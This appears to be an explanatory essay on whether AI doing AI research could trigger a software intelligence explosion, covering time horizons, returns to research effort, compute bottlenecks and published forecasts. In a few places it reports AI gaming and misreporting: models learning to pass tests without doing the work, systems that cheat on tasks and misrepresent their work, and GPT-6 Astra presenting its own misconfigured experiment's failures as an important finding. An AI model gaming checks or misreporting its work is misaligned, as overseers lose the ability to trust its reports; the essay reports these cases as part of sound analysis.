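The time horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. That is growth of between 3.3 and 8 times a year. If the time horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

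time horizon = H × 2^(t/d)

In early 2025 METR measured a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. Twenty months of growth at these rates would raise that to between 6 and 27 hours by late 2026. This fits what *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports, which is that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023 the best systems could complete only tasks that take seconds.

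At the same rates, AI systems would take between just under two years and a little over three to go from tasks that take a working week (40 hours) to tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours). Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. These figures are for a success rate of 50%, which is too low for most employers.

A longer time horizon also has to be translated into a share of the work. Tadepalli does this for AI research by assuming that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which very long tasks are rare but never disappear. The share of tasks longer than the time horizon h is then

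share out of reach = (m ÷ h)^k

where m is the length at which the pattern begins and k measures how quickly long tasks become rarer. If k is 1, each doubling of the time horizon halves the share that is out of reach. If k is 0.5, each doubling removes only 29% of it. Steady doubling therefore removes a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, and the last few take a long time. The calculation treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard, but some short tasks defeat models too.

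### Learning from checkable tasks

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in fields such as mathematics and programming has relied more on models' own attempts at problems. The method is called reinforcement learning, and a typical version works like this:

1. The developer collects problems along with a way to check each answer, such as a known solution or a set of tests for a computer program.
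2. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning as it goes.
3. A computer checks which attempts succeeded.
4. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.
5. The process repeats, with harder problems as the model improves.

The model can learn only from problems that it sometimes solves. If it succeeds with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

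chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.01%, the chance is only 1%, and the model will probably learn nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing from a problem it solves every time, because no attempt is better than the others. Developers therefore need a constant supply of tasks that are slightly too hard for their current models.

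They buy many of these from specialist companies. A task for an AI agent may include a simulated workplace, with files, email and software, and a program that checks the result. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such training environments over the following year. Companies also sell tasks for testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialist data suppliers to produce the 206 tasks in its benchmark GDPx (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

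A developer with enough money can therefore choose which missing abilities to work on next. The total cost depends on how much a model that practices one skill, such as programming, also improves at others, such as planning a marketing campaign.

The method also depends on how good the check is. A model can learn to pass tests without doing the job they were meant to measure, and training then makes this behaviour more common. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

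### Work that AI still does badly

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model's score on each task was the share of listed requirements it met, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

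The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the length limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

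Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

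These are a few tasks from a single employer, but they show that a model can be good at most parts of a job and still be unable to do it. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the model gets everything right about 1% of the time. Raising the chance to 82% increases this to 14%, and raising it to 98% increases it to 82%. Most of the increase in work that an employer can use unchecked therefore comes from the last stretch of steady improvement.

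In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work with AI, but it failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) tested whether AI could take over AI research, and the early evidence still suggested it could not.

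Scores are also low on GDPx, which covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. When SemiAnalysis launched it on November 1, 2026, the best model scored 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%. SemiAnalysis chose very hard tasks, and the best models lose points because their safety filters block some work in biology and cybersecurity. The low scores therefore do not show that AI is useless in these fields, but it still has a lot of room to improve.

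### Does fast progress require cheap feedback?

AI has improved very quickly in mathematics and programming, the two fields where computers can most easily check the work. The weaknesses Epoch found are mostly in work that a person has to judge. A plausible explanation is that AI gains abilities quickly only where feedback is easy to get.

The cost of checking a model's work can vary enormously. If a model makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, checking them all costs $6,400 when a computer does it for one cent per attempt, but $64 million when an expert charges $100 per attempt. Feedback can also be slow. A programmer's tests may finish within a minute, while an experiment on living cells may take two weeks, so a model that must see each result before choosing the next experiment gets only 26 results a year. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more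 on slower, noisier or costlier feedback.

Ordinary computer work, such as filling in forms and updating customer records, falls between these extremes. A program can often check the result, but each attempt takes a while. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task.

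Easily obtained feedback is only part of the explanation. Developers have also put a great deal of effort into mathematics and programming, partly because they can use better programming in their own work. AI systems can also improve at different rates in two fields that both have good automatic checks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. The type of task matters too, because a mathematical problem usually comes with everything needed to understand it, while an employee has to know what colleagues want and have already tried.

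Progress has also continued on tasks where feedback takes a lot of human work. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks, which people had to grade by hand, compared with 65% for Fable 5.1 a few weeks earlier. This is a large gain even if the two rounds are not exactly comparable. Developers can also write lists of requirements like Epoch's and have another AI model apply them, which takes much less human work. But this requires a grading model with good judgement. In Epoch's November test, models rated their own output above better work by people, and training against such a grader could reinforce the faults that a person would notice.

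The evidence therefore suggests that AI still gains abilities where feedback is hard to get, but more slowly. An early general AI could become far better than people at mathematics while it was still learning to run a laboratory or manage a team. The slower fields would then largely determine when takeoff ends. Some feedback in AI research is easier to get than in laboratory work, because an AI can change a program, run it and measure the result, so AI research could be among the abilities it gains early.

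### Forecasts and results

Most forecasters expected slower progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

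Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, predicted that the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 would be 32%, but models reached 94% in September. Forecasts that extend past trends can also be too low. Fable 5.2's score of 174 on Epoch's index of benchmark results was higher than expected from the trend before GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

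These forecasts were about things that are easy to count. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but not which abilities it still lacks. FrontierMath tests the kind of checkable problem on which models have improved fastest. A forecast that AI would learn every kind of office work as quickly as mathematics would have been too optimistic.

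## When does AI research done by AI speed itself up?

Bostrom's formula for the speed of takeoff is effort, which he calls "optimisation power", divided by difficulty, which he calls "recalcitrance". As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, progress adds to the effort, because better methods let a company run more, faster or more capable AI researchers on the same chips, and these researchers find still better methods. But recalcitrance also rises, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers can make only once.

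Other technologies have similar loops. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for instance. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do far more of the work of producing its successor than chips ever did. A developer can also start using a better model almost at once, while putting a better chip to use takes years of manufacturing and construction. The loop might therefore speed up even if the number of chips stayed the same. Self-sustaining acceleration of this kind is called a software intelligence explosion, where "software" means everything that improves AI apart from the hardware.

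### A simple model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company can run AI twice as efficiently, so the same chips support two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easy ideas have already been found. The table compares two cases, one where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one where it takes 1.5 times as many.

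| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (×3) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each doubling required exactly twice as many papers as the one before, every doubling would take two months.

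### Returns to research effort

Economists and AI forecasters summarise this balance in one number, r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If researchers have done 1,000 person-years of work so far and another 1,000 would double efficiency twice, r is 2.

For efficiency to double once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). After full automation, the AI workforce also doubles with each doubling of efficiency, which halves the time that a given amount of work takes. Therefore

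length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the ratio is 1 and progress continues at a steady exponential pace. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the case that fades and 1.7 in the case that accelerates.

The table shows how long software would take to become 2, 8, 32 and about 1,000 times as efficient if the first doubling after full automation took four months.

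| Gain in efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 8 times | 17 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 32 times | 40 months | 20 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 times | 18 years | 40 months | 17 months |

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. After ten doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. After ten doublings, when software is about 1,000 times as efficient, progress is about a twentieth as fast as at the start. The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first year, but they lead to very different takeoffs.

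Even an r below 1 allows a burst of fast progress, because full automation would suddenly add a large amount of research labour. Eth and Davidson suppose this shortens the first doubling of software efficiency to one month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. They think that is roughly comparable to a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware together. At r = 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

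Taken literally, the formula gives infinite progress in a finite time whenever r is above 1. In the example with r = 1.5, this happens after about 19 months. Nobody expects this in reality, because hardware limits what software can do. No method could make a pocket calculator do expert-level work, for example. As software approaches its limits, r must fall below 1, so the forecast depends on how far away those limits are as well as on the starting value of r.

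The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that even in theory, progress can keep accelerating without becoming infinite. The usual models make the rate of improvement proportional to some power of the current level, A. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord also shows that if the time one round of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, cannot fall below some minimum, the number of rounds in a year is limited and progress cannot become infinite, however large each improvement is.

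This makes the most extreme outcome less likely but does not rule out a fast takeoff. If each round takes at least a month and improves AI tenfold, AI could still improve a trillionfold in a year.

### More copies or faster thinking

An automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers leading AI companies currently employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. In one test of AI research, models generated about 500,000 tokens in the time a person would need for a day's work. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

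The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. But the first such systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, as Eth and Davidson note, even 10 million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people. Costs would fall as efficiency improved, so the high initial cost would delay the large workforce but not prevent it.

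A million researchers also do not work a thousand times as fast as a thousand researchers. They duplicate one another's work, and many steps have to wait for the result of an earlier one. Faster thinking avoids much of this problem, because one fast researcher can complete a long chain of steps in order. Davidson and Thomas Houlden put numbers on the difference in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). With their central assumptions,

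pace of software progress = (number of copies)^0.3 × (thinking speed)^0.5

where all three are multiples of their starting values. Thirty times as many copies make progress 2.8 times as fast, while thinking 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together they make it 15 times as fast. To match the effect of the 30-fold gain in speed with copies alone, a company would need about 290 times as many copies. Both exponents are below 1 partly because researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas, which the model holds constant.

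The penalty for working in parallel also affects how strongly progress accelerates. Let p be the number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. The formula for successive doublings then becomes

length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The simpler formula above assumes p = 1. With Davidson and Houlden's central value of 0.3, each doubling at r = 1.5 takes 0.93 times as long as the last, rather than 0.79 times. The pace would take about four and a half years to increase tenfold, rather than 17 months, and software would have to become 10 billion times as efficient in that time. Progress can therefore accelerate very gradually even when r is above 1.

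Researchers disagree widely about p. Chan and colleagues also calculate that the pace would increase tenfold in about 17 months, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. They use an r of about 1.4, but their p is 1.4, an average of estimates from three areas of AI. With that p, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, compared with only 1.2 times in Davidson and Houlden's central case. Adding researchers seems unlikely to help more than proportionally when a company already has millions of them, so 17 months looks optimistic as an estimate of acceleration alone.

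### Estimates from past research

Researchers estimate r by dividing the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson give a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4.

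They also report more careful estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |

The estimate for image recognition is probably the most relevant to modern AI, but its uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. In a later analysis for Epoch, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. According to Tadepalli, they estimated 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for image recognition (range 0.73 to 2.09). Of the three areas, only language models have a range entirely above 1.

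These numbers could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. Language models have borrowed important ideas from image recognition, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people who contributed to their progress. Most estimates also measure the computing needed to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing needed to run one. They usually leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools and instructions. Including them would raise r.

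The greatest weakness is that hardware grew rapidly throughout the period, so researchers could test their ideas in more and larger experiments each year, and some methods work well only at large scale. Eth and Davidson start with a best guess of 1 to 4 for r, and reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that one standard way of accounting for the compute used in experiments cuts their estimates to a third, which puts all of them below 1.

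Economists developed these models for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. After full automation, research effort could grow a hundredfold within months or years, so the value of r measured from past data might no longer hold, even if the measurement were perfect.

### From returns to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden use such estimates to forecast how large and fast a software intelligence explosion would be. They start with Epoch's estimate for image recognition and make five adjustments to it.

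| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

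Next they estimate how far software could improve. A person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up and learning. If the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They allow for a gap of between 100 and a million times. They then multiply this by 10,000 to 10 billion for improvements beyond human learning, since people spend only a small part of their lives studying anything relevant to AI research, and the brain had to evolve from slow, living parts. This gives a total possible improvement in efficiency of between a million and 10^16 times.

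Finally, they assume that full automation immediately makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They base this partly on the formula for copies and speed and partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speedup in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

Davidson and Houlden run the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, and find:

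- In about 60% of runs, AI makes more than three years of progress in one year.
- In about 40%, it makes that much progress in four months.
- In about 20%, it makes more than ten years of progress in one year.

A "year of progress" here means a year of recent progress from both software and hardware, or about ten times more effective compute, so three years means about 1,000 times more. Since the model assumes that software has recently provided half of all progress, software alone would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year.

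Six years of progress would be a millionfold improvement. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by Greenblatt that this could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. By this estimate, software improvements alone could turn early general AI into superintelligence.

Most of the speed in the central case comes from the initial jump. With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates, and r then declines as software approaches its limits. If earlier AI systems have already made the easy improvements, full automation will cause a smaller jump. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which AI takes over the research gradually, and their main conclusions stayed the same.

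Their forecast lies between two more extreme views. Bostrom thought the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence could plausibly take only days or weeks. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold.

Only the first number in the table of adjustments comes from a statistical analysis of AI research, and the others rely heavily on judgement. In the second step, Davidson and Houlden double r because they think that training a model with twice the effective compute is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice. Small experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If doubling effective compute were worth only one doubling of copies, the same calculation would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden warn of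 "garbage in, garbage out" and say they put little faith in the exact numbers.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress follows from investment in computing power, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Computing power and algorithms did improve together in the past, but that is also consistent with researchers driving the algorithmic progress. Past data cannot easily separate the two explanations, because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time.

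### How fast are algorithms improving?

All these calculations depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of it differ widely. An analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead compares models by their scores on many tests and finds a gain of about sixfold each year.

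*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that for models from 2023 to 2025, the computing needed to match a level that an earlier model had already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This "catch-up" progress is easier than reaching a level first, because later developers can copy methods and learn from published results. Critics objected that the estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had apparently used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods.

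At the other extreme, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. They traced most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to methods that help more as computing power grows. Improvements that help equally at any scale amounted to only a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period, or about 9% a year. If the number of chips stopped growing, developers might lose many of the gains that depend on scale.

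Algorithmic progress can be fast without r being high, since research effort may have grown just as fast. Tadepalli estimates that the number of research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The table shows the r implied by each rate of progress if effort grew at that pace.

| What improved | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training, methods that help at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 |
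| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Running open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Training, Epoch AI's comparison of test scores | 6 times | 2.1 |
| Training, catch-up progress | 16–60 times | 3.2–4.8 |

These values of r are only roughly comparable, because several of the rates come from earlier periods, when research effort may have grown more slowly. Whether they imply that progress would fade or accelerate can depend on the measure used.

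Statements from Anthropic staff suggest that algorithms matter a great deal. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually assumed.

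If outsiders overestimated the computing behind these models, they also underestimated how much the methods had improved, which supports the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. But the figure covers only the training of each finished model, and Anthropic may have used much more computing on the experiments that produced the methods. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His statement is therefore weak evidence of how fast algorithms would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

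### Capability and efficiency

The models so far treat doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to making them better. Ord says they describe an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that helped more. But a model in which numbers make up for ability can also be too optimistic. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his model from October 2026 separates two kinds of progress.

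In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that only people can do increasingly slow the research down. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but the AI workforce doesn't grow, so a company with enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers has to spread them over more and more kinds of work.

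Tadepalli gives each kind of progress its own version of r, and both must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The number σ describes how well extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. At σ = 0, extra work can't make up for the lack at all, and the human-only share has to shrink fastest. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an economic model by Epoch AI.

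To estimate efficiency growth, he combines four of the estimates of algorithmic progress and gives half the weight to the computing needed to run models. Efficiency then grows about 2.5 times a year, compared with 2.4 times for research staff. The formula uses continuous growth rates, so the ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the pace.

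For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. Combining these numbers gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

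| | Main estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges he considered plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, and only the efficiency condition in 7%. The 49% is how often an explosion occurs within the spread of published evidence, which comes from the past and is very noisy. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion.

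The simulations show more firmly that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. It had the lower returns in 80% of them. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

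This result depends on what counts as efficiency. If AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research projects, this counts in the model as more output on a task AI could already do. The model therefore leaves out an explosion in which AI researchers improve mainly through better judgement, which makes an explosion look less likely than it may be. It also leaves out experiment compute, which makes an explosion look more likely, and it assumes that people always keep some tasks.

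### Before full automation

AI research could also start to speed itself up while people still do part of it. This would happen if each improvement in AI raised research productivity enough to bring about the next improvement sooner, without more staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) roughly estimates the threshold at 15% more research productivity for each point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Anthropic would have met it if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

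The same paper considers a report that AI makes staff four times as productive, a figure that is very likely too high. Even that would imply a gain of only 9% per point, because staff time is just one of the things research needs. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself at that stage. But each point probably adds more than the last, because a slightly better assistant makes little difference when AI does hardly any of the research and a great deal when it does most of it. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

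## What could slow AI-driven AI research down?

AI systems could supply far more research labour than people do, but research also needs chips to test ideas on, time for training runs to finish, data for models to learn from and perhaps people for tasks that AI cannot do. If one of these grows much more slowly than the labour, it can become a bottleneck, and adding AI researchers then achieves little. Bottlenecks come on top of diminishing returns, which apply even when nothing is in short supply.

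### Experiment compute

In a software intelligence explosion, a company with 1,000 times as many researchers and no extra chips could run only a thousandth as many experiments for each one. How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Good researchers reject bad ideas before testing them, design smaller tests and learn more from each result.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the same kind of number as the σ for research tasks in Tadepalli's model, but here it describes how well labour can replace compute. If the two are equally important at the start,

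research effort = (½ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and compute doesn't.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI researchers, who pointed out that inputs in other parts of the economy often limit one another in this way, but knew of no good estimate for AI research.

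Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending grew. This suggests that compute and labour can easily replace each other, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

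But a given amount of compute may become less useful to researchers as models grow. If a method has to work on the largest models, researchers must test it on models of nearly that size. A company whose research compute and largest training run both grow 100-fold can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of compute. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as if researchers' labor could not replace them. This time σ came out at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

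If σ is above 1, an explosion depends on the returns to research effort, as in models that ignore compute. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

Better algorithms do not necessarily remove the compute bottleneck. Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's report that algorithmic improvements reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This holds when the experiments are on models of a given capability. But suppose a company halves the compute needed for training and uses the freed compute to double the effective size of its next model. If its experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, it can run no more of them than before.

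The data are too weak to decide between the two calculations. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, in effect assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

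A company could get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small models. If AI researchers learned to rely on tests a tenth of the present size, the same chips would support ten times as many. They would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests, because otherwise the number of useful experiments they could run on those chips would stop growing.

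σ may also change. Whitfill has suggested that it could start above 1 and fall below it later, in which case progress would accelerate for a while and then fizzle out. To find out, AI companies could give comparable research teams different compute budgets at random, one of the experiments that Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

In practice, the number of chips would not stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a wider loop in which better AI raises economic output, and the income pays for more chips and data. This loop could relieve a shortage of compute, but only as fast as factories can make chips and builders can finish data centres.

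### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Even if researchers could test every idea with little compute, some of the best ideas might bring little benefit without larger training runs. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* argues this, using experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on old and new types of language model. With 10^15 operations of training, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one to reach the same performance. With 30 times as much training, this advantage grew to 26-fold. In that range, each tenfold increase in compute made the advantage about 2.6 times as large.

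Growth in computing power can therefore look like progress from new ideas. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from switching to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and from better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. If training runs stopped growing, old innovations like these would stop becoming more valuable, and AI researchers would have to find new ones that help a lot at the existing scale.

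The extrapolation is bold because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the trend has to hold for another factor of 100,000. The essay's author also thinks that much of the recent progress came from better training data. That could explain why models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. So could better algorithms, which Kaplan has said are the main source of recent gains. Better data might help at any scale, but nobody has established that either.

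The essay's author guesses that software has been improving about tenfold a year, rather than the threefold that some earlier estimates of r assumed, which makes an explosion more likely. But if larger training runs produced much of that improvement, researchers contributed less to it, and r is lower. Overall, the author came to think an explosion less likely, but still gave about a 15% chance that software would become 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

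Compute for experiments and compute for training are separate constraints, though both can hold back the same innovation. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, so a researcher who could train only small models might have given up on it.

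### Training time

Training a leading model can take three months or more. The AIs doing the research can keep working during the run, but they are all copies of the old model, so the research can't benefit from the new model until it is ready. Ord showed that three-month rounds of improvement would rule out infinite progress, but takeoff could still be fast.

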